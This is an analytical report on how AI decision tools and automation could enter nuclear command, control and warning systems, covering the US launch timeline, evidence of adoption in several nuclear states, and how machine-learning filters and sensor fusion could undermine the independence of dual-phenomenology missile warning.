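# Nuclear deterrence and AI: decision tools and unmanned systems around strategic nuclear forces

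## How nuclear forces are commanded and what AI could do in them

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect unacceptable nuclear retaliation. The states that rely on it keep missiles, submarines and bombers ready for use, and their leaders control these forces through sensors, command posts and radio links. Several of these states are adopting artificial intelligence (AI) to sort the data from these networks and advise commanders. They are also building drones, or unmanned vehicles, for the air and the sea. Some are meant to support nuclear forces, some could threaten them, and a few are meant to carry nuclear weapons. How each tool affects the risk of nuclear war depends a good deal on where in the system it is used. The United States publishes far more about its own system than other nuclear-armed states do about theirs, so most of the public detail is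 about the American system.

### Deterrence and the forces behind it

A threat of retaliation deters only if the attacker believes the means of retaliation would survive the attack. Strategists call the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack a second-strike capability. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of American nuclear command, traces the idea to the late 1950s, when Albert Wohlstetter argued that deterrence needed forces able to survive an attack and Bernard Brodie analyzed how long-range missiles changed the older logic of war.

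Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear-armed state sees an advantage in striking first, even in a crisis. If each side could retaliate after the other's worst possible attack, neither gains by firing early. But a side that doubts its forces would survive has a reason to fire early, and an opponent who knows of that doubt has a reason to fire even earlier. A better sensor can therefore damage stability merely by convincing a government that its opponent could find and destroy its weapons. Attacking an opponent's nuclear weapons, rather than its cities or industry, is called counterforce.

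The United States divides its strategic weapons among three kinds of force, each hard to attack for a different reason. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) are in hardened underground silos. An attacker knows where the silos are but has to strike each one accurately. The missiles can launch as little as two minutes after their crews receive an order, and nobody can recall them after launch. Russia also has ICBMs on mobile launchers, which it can disperse in a crisis.

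Missile submarines survive by hiding underwater, which limits their communication with the outside world. A submerged boat depends on very low-frequency radio signals that penetrate seawater, which aircraft trailing long wire antennas can transmit. Submarines also take longer to fire than silos, about 15 minutes after an order.

Bombers are easy targets on the ground, so they must take off to survive an attack. For this reason, the US Air Force put much of its bomber fleet on alert in the late 1950s. Bombers can also turn back, which missiles cannot do, so a government can send them up as a signal or a precaution without committing itself to war.

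The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* describes the three legs of the nuclear triad as complementary. A breakthrough in tracking submarines would not make the silos more vulnerable, nor would more accurate missiles threaten submarines at sea. But all three legs share the command system. In the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, lists that system among the acutely vulnerable parts of the American deterrent, along with the silos and with bombers in their normal peacetime posture.

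### The five functions of command

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors and links a state uses to warn, direct and restrain its nuclear forces. The American system has more than 250 components, according to *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), and grew piece by piece over decades. The Nuclear Posture Review divides the system's work into five functions.

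Detection, warning and attack characterisation come first. Infrared satellites detect the heat of rocket engines, and radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom detect the missiles later in flight. Because the two kinds of sensor use different physical effects, a fault or natural event that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. Specialists call this double check dual phenomenology. Characterisation means working out how many missiles are coming, from where, and towards what.

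Adaptive nuclear planning produces the options a president would choose from. The president issues guidance on aims, the Pentagon turns it into more specific instructions, and planners at U.S. Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces, match weapons to targets. Lawyers review the results. Former officials interviewed for *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) described this work as continuous. If Russia dismantles some silos, for example, planners take them out of the plan. "Adaptive" refers to building a new option during a crisis. The officials said planners can do that fairly quickly for a handful of weapons, but a large strike with entirely new objectives would take longer than a crisis allows.

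Decision-making conferencing connects the president to commanders and advisers through secure calls. Participants discuss the threat in an emergency conference, and a more formal decision conference begins once the president wants to consider nuclear options. Only the president can order nuclear use, and the advisers have no vote. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, wrote in a 2021 memo to Congress that he was in the "chain of communication" but not in the chain of command for a launch (cited in Congressional Research Service, 2024).

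The next function is receiving and carrying out presidential orders. A command centre checks the president's identity, converts the decision into a short encrypted message and sends it by several routes, and the crews compare it with codes they already hold. The remaining function, managing and directing forces, covers the everyday work of assigning, training, deploying and maintaining them, as well as the means to stop an operation that has begun.

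Nuclear command systems have to meet two conflicting demands. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the U.S. Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, gives the rule that a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president has authorised it and must never do so otherwise. Officials shorten this to "always/never". The "always" requires speed, backup communication links and crews who act on a valid order, while the "never" requires locks, checks and delay.

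The department sets numerical limits for part of the "never". Before a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation in normal conditions must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In an accident such as a fire or an aircraft crash, the limit is one in a million per event. Engineers meet these limits mostly with passive features, such as barriers that keep stray electrical energy away from critical parts. At least two qualified people, each able to spot a mistake by the other, must also be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon. The signal that conveys human intent cannot be stored in the weapon's memory, so a person has to enter it.

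These safeguards protect well against accidents and unauthorised acts, but not against a valid order based on a mistake. If a president orders a launch because of a false warning, the locks open as designed. Knight-Boyle likewise argues that preventing miscalculation depends on people and the quality of what they know at the time. Much of the argument about AI in nuclear command concerns this gap in protection.

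### From detection to decision

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a timeline for an American response to a Russian missile attack. The timeline assumes that the president chooses launch on warning, which means firing after sensors detect an attack but before its warheads arrive.

| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the missiles' exhaust and send the data to warning centres |
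| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in an attack, and their commanders hear a first briefing |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president and call in the advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The STRATCOM commander explains the threat, the options and their consequences, and recommends one |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight; warning teams confirm the attack and update the likely targets |
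| 10–17 | The president deliberates and may consult others |
| 17–20 | The president gives an order and proves his or her identity; the Pentagon sends the order out |
| 20–27 | Crews verify the order and the ICBMs leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to detonate in the United States |
| 35–40 | American submarines begin to launch |

The president has about seven minutes here, after a one-minute briefing. Blair gave a figure of roughly six minutes in the Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*, Knight-Boyle reports an expert estimate of under ten from the moment of notification, and Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two to three at best for weighing alternatives. These estimates differ partly because they start at different points and allow different amounts of time to check for a false alarm. They also assume missiles launched from the far side of the world. A missile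 from a submarine near the American coast could arrive in 15 minutes, when the president, on Blair's schedule, would still be deliberating.

Radar confirmation arrives while the president is already deliberating, and Knight-Boyle notes that a president under pressure might decide before it comes. Software can do little about this delay, since a radar cannot detect the missile until it rises into view. Software could do more to shorten the time between the first satellite signal and the president's briefing. If better tools let officers finish this stage five minutes sooner, the president would have twelve minutes instead of seven. Hays similarly suggests that clearer warning data could allow a longer conference with more people. The gain would disappear if commanders used the saved minutes to act sooner.

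The deadline comes mainly from the silos. Sending the order, verifying it and launching the missiles takes about ten minutes, so a president who wants to launch them before they are hit has to decide by about minute 17. The submarines don't face this deadline. In Blair's timeline, they fire after the first Russian warheads have landed. A president could therefore wait, lose many of the ICBMs and still retaliate. The strongest reason against waiting is that command is vulnerable. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) warns that if the president dies before acting, getting a usable decision from a successor would be very difficult. On the other hand, a president who launches on a false alarm cannot recall the missiles.

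American planners accepted the risk gradually. A 1968 Air Force history published by the National Security Archive (2019) suggested a "fire on warning doctrine" as the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at the ICBM fields. The option entered official war plans under Presidents Carter and Reagan, despite criticism from inside the government. Today Washington does not disclose whether it would fire on warning, fire after the first detonations or ride out the whole attack. Hays describes this ambiguity as deliberate, intended to deny an attacker any confidence in a surprise strike.

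### Automation, machine learning and language models

Computers have been part of this system from the start. In the 1950s the United States built SAGE (the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), an air-defence network against Soviet bombers and one of the first computer networks. Its machines processed radar data, tracked aircraft and guided interceptors towards them. In 1957 the Soviet Union developed an ICBM that could reach American territory in under thirty minutes, and the line of Arctic radars that the United States and Canada had just finished could not detect it. The Air Force then built the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a set of much larger radars whose computers filtered cluttered returns to find possible missiles, a job that Hays judges too difficult for unaided operators. From about 1970 the infrared satellites of the Defense Support Program also automatically recognised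 missile plumes against the Earth's background heat.

All three are forms of fixed-rule automation, in which programmers write the rules and the same input always gives the same output. A warning program might flag a heat source that brightens and moves like a rising rocket, then pass it to an operator for validation. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, count such programs as AI, along with expert systems, which apply stored specialist knowledge to new cases. Engineers can read and test the rules, and Mishra and Reiner note that nuclear planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning they can inspect. However, the rules cover only situations that the programmers anticipated.

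Cold War planners also limited the automation by separating warning from attack. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) ran the sensors and judged what they showed, while Strategic Air Command would have carried out a strike. Hays credits this separation with lowering the risk of an automatic or accidental launch, and it mattered in 1979 and 1980, when the warning system produced false alarms.

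In machine learning, by contrast, the program derives its rule from examples. Engineers give it past data, and it adjusts itself until its outputs fit. Deep learning, the branch behind most recent progress, does this with many layers of simple computing units and is good at recognising patterns in images, speech and sonar or radio signals. One nuclear use is in maintenance, where a program trained on records of past breakdowns can predict which generator or radio is likely to fail, so that a crew can replace it in time. The method suits this task because equipment breaks often enough to supply examples, and a wrong prediction usually leads to nothing worse than a needless repair. It suits missile warning less well because there are too few real attacks to learn from and an error could have far worse consequences.

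A large language model is a deep-learning system trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, so it can summarise documents, answer questions and draft prose. In a nuclear headquarters, it could condense a night's intelligence reports for officers preparing a conference. Hays describes more ambitious decision-support tools, meaning software that assesses a situation or proposes options and leaves the decision to a person. They would use databases and written intelligence to simulate how an adversary might react to an American move and to point out options that staff had overlooked.

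A language model's summary is harder to check than an alarm triggered by a fixed rule. When a rule flags a missile, an operator can go back to the sensor reading that set it off. When a model leaves out the one report that contradicts the rest, the reader can find the omission only by going back to the original reports. Staff preparing a routine morning briefing may have time to do that, but the officers on Blair's timeline, with one minute to brief the president, would not.

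## How far AI analysis has entered nuclear forces

The United States has so far used AI in its nuclear forces mainly for supporting tasks, helping to defend computer networks and sort data. American officials have announced no role for it in a president's decision to launch or in how crews carry out the order. There is much less public evidence on other nuclear-armed states, and most of it consists of general military AI programmes and promises about human control.

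The evidence for AI in nuclear forces varies widely in strength. An official account of a tool doing a particular nuclear task is good evidence. A plan or a request to industry shows only that someone wants the tool, and a general military AI programme shows only that a country may be able to build it. A government that says nothing may have no such tool or may be keeping one secret.

### What Strategic Command has told Congress

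In STRATCOM's annual statement to Congress in March 2025, its commander, General Anthony Cotton, wrote about AI mostly in the future tense. He told senators that the command "will use" AI to speed up human decisions, but that it needed data scientists and computing platforms that could handle several levels of classification. He also wrote that the military still had to bridge a gap before the nuclear systems could adopt AI.

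Cotton was most specific about cybersecurity. STRATCOM was leading an effort to detect intrusions into nuclear command networks, and he wanted AI to help staff see what was happening and respond in time. He promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons, meaning that those actions cannot proceed until a person approves them.

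A year later, in its March 2026 statement, the command used firmer language. It called AI "integral" to its mission and named two uses, network defence and the analysis of large data streams.

Two outside assessments from the same year describe more limited use. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, the defence analysts Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department was concentrating its AI work on planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work, and had recently used AI to support its campaign in Iran. Hays found in January that STRATCOM had begun to explore AI, but that the United States had made no explicit decision to use it at the critical decision points in nuclear command.

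All three accounts can be true. STRATCOM was describing its own work, while Scharre and Depp were ranking the priorities of the whole Pentagon, so a tool could matter a great deal to the command and still get little of the department's attention. Neither use that STRATCOM named requires the decision Hays was looking for. Software that spots an intruder on a network, for example, does not advise a president on whether to launch. Scharre and Depp also cite cybersecurity as ongoing nuclear AI work. The word "integral" comes from a document written for the committees that oversee the command's budget, and it does not show how many people use the tools or how heavily they rely on them.

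In a statement to Congress in April 2026, Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara (2026) wrote that the Air Force manages about three-quarters of the more than 150 systems in the nuclear command network. (Cortino and Murphy's figure of 250 was for components.) The statement, *FY27 Budget Request for Nuclear Forces and Atomic Energy Defense Activities*, describes new satellites, a new airborne command post and new cybersecurity programmes without mentioning AI. A short budget statement omits a great deal, including classified programmes. Still, if AI were central to the current modernisation, Gebara would have had good reason to advertise it.

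### The American system, function by function

The table sets out the American evidence by type of work. Network defence has its own row because it protects all five functions of nuclear command.

| Work | What is public | What remains secret or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Network defence | AI is entering use | Which networks it covers, and whether it can act without approval |
| Detection and warning | Fixed-rule automation is in use; developers are exploring machine learning | Whether any learned model feeds live warnings |
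| Planning | Analysts have proposed language models and simulations | Whether planners already use them |
| Conferences with the president | No announced use | How much AI-sorted material reaches the briefings |
| Sending and carrying out orders | No announced use | Details of the software and codes |
| Managing and maintaining forces | The Air Force is seeking an AI tool for missile maintenance | How far similar tools have spread |

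Network defence, like maintenance, suits machine learning because examples are plentiful and most mistakes do little harm. Monitoring software records normal activity on a network, such as which machines exchange messages and when. A program trained on these records can flag unusual activity for an analyst to investigate. STRATCOM also runs a Cyber Instrumentation Pilot at the direction of Congress. Cotton described it as a common approach to security across nuclear command networks, designed to work with other analytic tools.

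The danger grows if the software can act on what it finds. A program that reroutes messages around a suspected attack could accidentally cut off someone the president needs to hear from. Hays rates this kind of automatic rerouting as a medium risk.

The missile warning systems now in use still depend on older automation. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes them as semi-automated and discusses how AI could improve the way officers process and verify their data. Hays reports that engineers are exploring AI to help distinguish missiles from space debris or reflected sunlight, and that the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* identifies early-warning sensors and decision-support tools as where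 AI will first take a larger role.

Maintenance is further from any launch decision. TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years* reported in August 2026 that the Air Force wanted a single AI interface for maintenance data on the Minuteman III, the current American ICBM, because about 60 disconnected systems hold that data now. The missile entered service in 1970, and its replacement, the Sentinel, will not be ready before the early 2030s. Officers on a 2025 panel covered in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* also wanted AI for maintenance, logistics and processing intelligence. Hays puts predictive maintenance in his lowest risk group, alongside training simulators and routine equipment checks.

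Recommendations to use AI in planning outnumber reports of its use. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues that the Pentagon should use language models to understand how a conflict might escalate. He was still urging this in August 2026, which suggests that it was not yet established practice, or at least not one he knew of. The two war games that STRATCOM sponsors each year on political and military decision-making would be an obvious place to try such models, but Cotton described those games without mentioning AI.

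The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 contains a more ambiguous item called Project Grant. The Pentagon says the project will move deterrence "from static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". That could mean software that estimates how an opponent reacts to military moves. In its description, the Pentagon does not specify whether the project includes nuclear deterrence.

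Hays discusses AI in the transmission of orders only as a possibility. It might help crews confirm that an order is genuine or notice an equipment fault, but an opponent might corrupt or deceive the software. Speed also isn't always welcome at this stage. Hays notes that designers built the final electronic locks on the weapons to slow the process down and leave time for human oversight.

The age of the system partly explains the slow pace. Many components began as analogue equipment, and the military is only now replacing them with digital ones. A machine-learning program needs digital records in a consistent form, which older equipment may not produce. The Federation of American Scientists (2025) judged that the American system was not ready for rapid AI adoption and that the government had no guidance to manage it. Section 1638 of a 2024 defence law had already stated that AI should not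 compromise nuclear safeguards, but this general principle does not specify how engineers should test a particular tool. Experts cited by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) still saw considerable room for policy to reduce the risks.

The current modernisation of nuclear command systems will affect how easily AI can be added later. In his 2025 statement, Cotton reported that STRATCOM had published three documents in the previous year setting requirements for the next generation of these systems, and that it expected to publish six more in 2025. Building a common data format into the systems makes it easier to add a learning program later, even if nobody has yet decided to do so.

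### Entry through conventional networks

A nuclear headquarters can come to depend on AI without buying any, because much of its information comes from other organisations. STRATCOM relies on data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. Before he took over STRATCOM, Vice Admiral Richard Correll said it also depends on U.S. Space Command, which manages the military's sensors and satellite communications worldwide (*Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*). U.S. Cyber Command defends the systems and data that give the other commands warning. If any of these organisations adopts AI, the results can reach nuclear staff in an ordinary report or data feed, and the officers who read it may not know that software selected the material.

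The Maven Smart System is the most prominent tool that could have this effect. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to speed up the analysis of surveillance data, mainly by using AI to detect objects in it. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that Maven is now a wider programme and the Smart System is its main software platform. The platform combines many data feeds, including one from software that recognises targets automatically. Palantir, which integrates the platform, had a Maven contract with a ceiling of more than $1 billion by May 2025. In March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* described a memo in which Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg backed making Maven a programme of record, a status that brings stable funding.

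Whether Maven has reached nuclear planners is harder to establish. Bloomberg Government reports that every combatant command uses it, and STRATCOM is a combatant command. But the article equates combatant commands with regional theatres, and STRATCOM's functions are worldwide, so its claim may not cover STRATCOM. Even if STRATCOM's staff do use Maven, they may use it only for non-nuclear work, such as planning long-range conventional strikes or overseeing the military's use of the radio spectrum.

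The Joint Staff is a clearer route for AI analysis to reach nuclear decisions. CSIS lists it among Maven's users, and it serves the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who takes part in the conferences that inform a president about nuclear options. Suppose the United States is fighting a conventional war against a nuclear-armed state, and Maven labels a group of vehicles as mobile missile launchers. An analyst accepts the label, a Joint Staff officer puts the launchers into the morning briefing, and STRATCOM's planners hear that the enemy has dispersed its missiles. A person approved each step and nobody used AI inside the nuclear command system, but the planners' understanding of the enemy still depends partly on software that classifies images. It is unclear whether Cotton's promise about actions "critical to informing" the president would cover Maven's initial label.

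Joint command networks could make such transfers routine. Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control (CJADC2) is the Pentagon's effort to connect the sensors, weapons and command posts of all the services, using AI to combine the data. The Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System uses similar methods to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it. Hays notes that CJADC2 focuses on conventional operations and that the Air Force system has no formal role in nuclear operations. But he also argues that the modernisation of nuclear command must fit in with CJADC2, and considers CJADC2's tools for detecting threats and sharing information directly relevant to strategic forces. Conventional and nuclear command networks could therefore become integrated through a series of technical decisions, without any single decision to bring AI into nuclear command.

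AI may reach nuclear staffs sooner through ordinary office software. The Department of War says the GenAI.mil service offers all Pentagon personnel access to commercial language models, including Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Officers in nuclear posts could presumably use it to draft or summarise documents, although classification rules limit what they can enter.

The journalist Daniel Boguslaw sees faster movement than Scharre and Depp do. In *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, published in The New Republic in June 2026, he argues from contracts, government documents and commanders' statements that the AI used against Iran is now coming to the nuclear arsenal. He focuses mainly on "left of launch" operations, which use cyberattacks, sabotage or air strikes to try to stop an enemy's missiles before launch. Because these operations depend on intelligence about the enemy's forces,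 his argument is stronger support for the idea that AI is entering nuclear forces indirectly than for a claim that it has entered American launch decisions.

ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a discussion with the former American officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, similarly describes AI as "starting to creep into" nuclear command and early warning. Such gradual entry could happen without a formal policy decision, and outsiders would have difficulty seeing it.

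### France and Britain

France created a single agency for military AI in 2024, the Agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense (AMIAD). It works on AI for administration, for command and intelligence, and for use inside weapons and vehicles. The command and intelligence tools matter most for nuclear deterrence because they could affect the information a French president receives in a crisis. AMIAD and projects such as Arcadia are evidence that France is investing in military AI, but not that its missile submarines or nuclear-armed aircraft depend on it.

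France has addressed AI in its deterrent more directly in diplomatic texts. In 2022 it joined Britain and the United States in a pledge to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. A government could keep that pledge while using AI to sort intelligence, as long as people remained involved. There is therefore good evidence of France's declared policy but only weak evidence of its practice.

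In its 2022 Defence AI Strategy, the British government promised to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems. This wording allows for such use without confirming it. Britain might also receive AI-processed information from its allies, since it hosts one of the radars in the American warning network and CSIS reports that NATO allies use Maven. British nuclear staff could therefore come to rely on American AI before their government adopts its own, but this is an inference from shared systems, not a documented case.

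### China and Russia

In November 2024, China and the United States agreed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step but say that much work remains. The agreement does not specify what software the Chinese military may use to detect an attack or prepare advice.

China has a growing reason to want such software. Gebara reports that China is moving towards launch on warning and has probably loaded more than 100 missile silos in three new fields. Launch on warning leaves only minutes to confirm an attack, and AI might speed up confirmation. Chinese military planners have also for years promoted "intelligentised" warfare, the use of AI across most military activities. There is strong evidence that China wants military AI, but the evidence for its use in nuclear command is circumstantial, and the account of China's nuclear posture comes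 from a rival's air force.

Russia did not join the Western pledge of 2022. Its defence ministry set up a department for AI that year, and Russia has long experience of automation in nuclear command. The best-known example is Perimeter, a Soviet-era system for ordering retaliation if an attack destroys the leadership. Perimeter is evidence of a willingness to automate, but it predates modern machine learning and so is little guide to Russia's use of AI today.

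Russia claimed in February 2024 to have modernised 95% of its nuclear forces, according to Gebara. New equipment may supply more of the digital data that AI needs, but the percentage does not show what software came with the equipment. The evidence on Russia's policy is weaker than the evidence on French or British policy, and the evidence on its practice is no better than theirs.

### India and Pakistan

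India established a Defence AI Council and a Defence AI Project Agency in 2019, and in 2022 its defence ministry presented 75 AI products for military use. Pakistan's air force opened a Centre of Artificial Intelligence and Computing in 2020. These are general military programmes, so they are only weak evidence about AI in nuclear forces.

India and Pakistan are so close that a missile fired by one could reach the other within minutes, well short of the half hour in Blair's American timeline. This gives both countries a possible motive to use AI for faster analysis, but officers would also have less time to check the result. A contract or official account that named India's Strategic Forces Command or Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division, which manage the two arsenals, would be much stronger evidence of such use than either country's general investment in AI.

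## Detecting a missile attack with AI

Machine learning has a clear use in missile warning, because the sensors detect far more harmless objects and reflections than missiles, and officers have only minutes to tell them apart. But a warning goes through several steps before it reaches a president, and machine learning could help or fail differently at each one.

### From infrared signal to missile track

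*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains how the American Defense Support Program satellites detect missiles. Each satellite carries a telescope with a line of about 6,000 infrared detectors. The satellite spins once every ten seconds, sweeping the line across the whole visible face of the Earth, and each detector measures the light from patches about a kilometre wide.

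The designers chose wavelengths that water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb. The lower atmosphere therefore blocks most of the sunlight reflected from the ground and low clouds, so the Earth looks dark to the satellite. The atmosphere also hides a missile until it has climbed 10 to 15 kilometres. The designers accepted this delay, about a minute for most ICBMs, in exchange for fewer false alarms. Software cannot shorten the delay, because the missile's light does not reach the detector before then.

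A processor on the satellite then filters the data, removing the slowly changing part of the background and keeping any signal brighter than a set threshold. It sends only about 0.5 percent of the collected data to the ground. Raising the threshold removes more clutter but might also miss a dim missile. Machine learning could adjust the threshold to the season, the angle of the sun and the cloud cover. But if one region often produced bright flashes at dawn, the program might learn to suppress everything bright there at dawn, including a launch. Analysts on the ground could not correct the mistake because they would never receive the signal.

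Soviet and later Russian satellites sent nearly all their raw data to the ground. Forden and colleagues point out that this gave engineers a detailed record of the natural background over many years. A learning program needs that kind of record, but the American design discarded most of the data.

Software then compares each sweep with the ones before and after it. In ten seconds a real missile usually moves into a neighbouring patch, while most natural false signals hardly move. The software links the moving signals into a track, which shows the object's speed and direction. A learned model might follow a faint missile through gaps in the data, or separate missiles launched close together. But it might also link unrelated flashes into a track for a missile that does not exist, or merge two missiles into one and give leaders a wrong count.

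### Telling missiles from false tracks

Classification is the step where the American military has publicly tested machine learning. *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) reports that Space Force staff track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. That means five or six real events a month, any of which could be a test launch or a missile fired in a regional war.

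Sodders describes a project that uses software to classify each track as real or false from dozens of features, such as its motion, speed and altitude. In a trial on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the software removed 80% of the false ones without discarding any real event. At that rate, staff would have about 240 false alarms for every real event instead of 1,200.

This saves a lot of work, but it is weaker evidence that the software would never miss a missile. If the trial had the same mix of tracks as everyday operations, only about 83 in every 100,000 were real missiles. A program that missed one real missile in thirty on average would still have about a 6% chance of catching all 83. The trial may have included more real missiles, but Sodders does not give the number.

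Systematic misses would be far worse than random ones, which would matter little in a large attack because hundreds of other tracks would remain. If an opponent introduced a missile that flew unlike any in the training data, the software might reject every one for the same reason. John Stengel of Northrop Grumman, which develops the software, told the defence news outlet C4ISRNET that engineers have to add new foreign weapons to the training scenarios as they appear. They can add a weapon only after someone has observed it or predicted how it will fly.

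Much also depends on what happens to a rejected track. Sodders describes software that reduces the false events "presented to operators", which suggests that some tracks never reach a person. Stengel described a system that marks doubtful tracks but still shows them to the operator, who decides. The second design is safer but saves less work. The Space Force planned to accept the software for operational use by early 2025, but in November 2026 Agahi still described what it could do "if successful".

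### Radar confirmation and the report to leaders

Radar provides the second half of the dual-phenomenology check, and the things that cause false alarms on radar rarely cause them on an infrared satellite. In October 1960, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a new American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and generated a report of a missile attack. An infrared satellite would not have confirmed the report, because the moon does not give off heat like a rising rocket. Sunlight on a cloud can cause a false alarm on a satellite, but it does not produce a warhead's radar echo.

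Russia benefited from this difference in January 1995. Its radars detected a scientific rocket launched from Norway, and Forden and colleagues show that the rocket's speed, altitude and discarded parts closely resembled those of an American Trident missile. Its path was also consistent with a high-altitude nuclear explosion meant to blind the radars before a larger attack. But Russian satellites were watching the American ICBM fields and detected no launches there. This was only partly reassuring, because the satellites could not rule out further Trident launches from submarines. That may be why Russian leaders reportedly followed the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert.

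At this step, machine learning could help separate warheads from debris and match radar tracks to infrared tracks. But a program designed on the assumption that every satellite detection has a radar counterpart may match a false infrared track to a harmless object nearby.

*Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) states that the American system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected a threat. On Blair's timeline, however, the first call to the president is made without waiting for radar detection.

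Officers also assess a warning in stages. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate investigation, describes three levels of conference. Duty officers began with a missile display conference. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, and a missile attack conference would have included the president. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences and 147 about detections that might have threatened North America. Only four warnings reached the second level, and none had ever reached the third.

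AI could assemble the evidence for such a conference and, as Agahi suggests, flag readings that may come from a faulty sensor. The main risk is that it would oversimplify. A display that reads "attack, 97% confidence" doesn't show whether the satellites and radars agree or whether one of them has detected nothing. Agahi also notes that a program can recognise a launch without understanding the political and military situation that determines whether it is a threat or a test.

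### How much an alarm proves

Even a very accurate warning system produces mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose the chance of an attack in some period is one in a million. A sensor detects 99.9% of attacks and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a false alarm in the same period. These are invented numbers, chosen to make the arithmetic simple. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the chance that an alarm means a real attack:

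(0.000001 × 0.999) ÷ (0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.999999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

In ten billion such periods, there would be 10,000 attacks, and the sensor would detect 9,990 of them. It would also give about a million false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be real.

A second sensor of the same quality, with errors independent of the first's, would confirm about 9,980 of the 9,990 detected attacks. It would repeat only one in 10,000 of the million false alarms, or about 100. When both sensors raise an alarm, the chance of a real attack therefore rises to about 99%.

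A second alarm adds evidence only to the extent that it is independent of the first. If both alarms pass through the same AI model and a fault in that model caused the first, it will cause the second as well. All million false alarms then become double alarms, and the chance of a real attack stays near 1% even though the officers see two alarms.

Real systems probably fall somewhere between full independence and full dependence. The table uses the same numbers but varies the share of the first sensor's false alarms that a common fault also causes in the second.

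| False alarms caused by a shared fault | Chance that a double alarm means a real attack |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% |
| All | 1% |

Even a small proportion of shared faults removes most of the benefit of a second warning channel. If one false alarm in a hundred comes from a fault common to both channels, a double alarm is no more likely to be real than false. Engineers use the term common-mode failure when a single cause disables or corrupts several safeguards at once.

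The result also depends on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. If leaders in a severe crisis put the chance at one in a thousand instead of one in a million, a single alarm implies a 91% chance of attack. A false alarm is just as likely as before, but everyone has more reason to believe it.

### How a shared AI layer could defeat the second sensor

The simplest way to lose the independence of infrared and radar warnings is to feed both kinds of data into one model that produces a single assessment. This is called sensor fusion. By combining two signals that are each too weak to raise an alarm, a fused model could detect a missile that separate systems would miss. Saltini and colleagues also expect AI-driven fusion to reduce false positives and speed up confirmation. Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would combine satellite,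 radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might overlook.

Yet a fused model could make fewer errors overall while making the worst kind, a false alarm from both sensors at once, more common. Suppose a filter removes 80% of each sensor's false alarms in the example, cutting the rate from 1 in 10,000 periods to 1 in 50,000. With two separate filters, a false double alarm would occur once in 2.5 billion periods, down from once in 100 million. But suppose both sensors use the same filter, and 1% of the remaining false alarms come from a fault in it that triggers both alarms at once. A false double alarm would then occur about once in five million periods, twenty times as often as without AI. Staff would probably notice the drop in daily false alarms long before the added danger.

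Separate models can share faults too. If two teams train an infrared model and a radar model on the same simulated attacks, any mistake in the simulation would affect both. Or the radar software might be set to accept weaker evidence of a missile wherever an infrared satellite alarm predicts one. The radar's confirmation would then depend partly on the satellite's detection.

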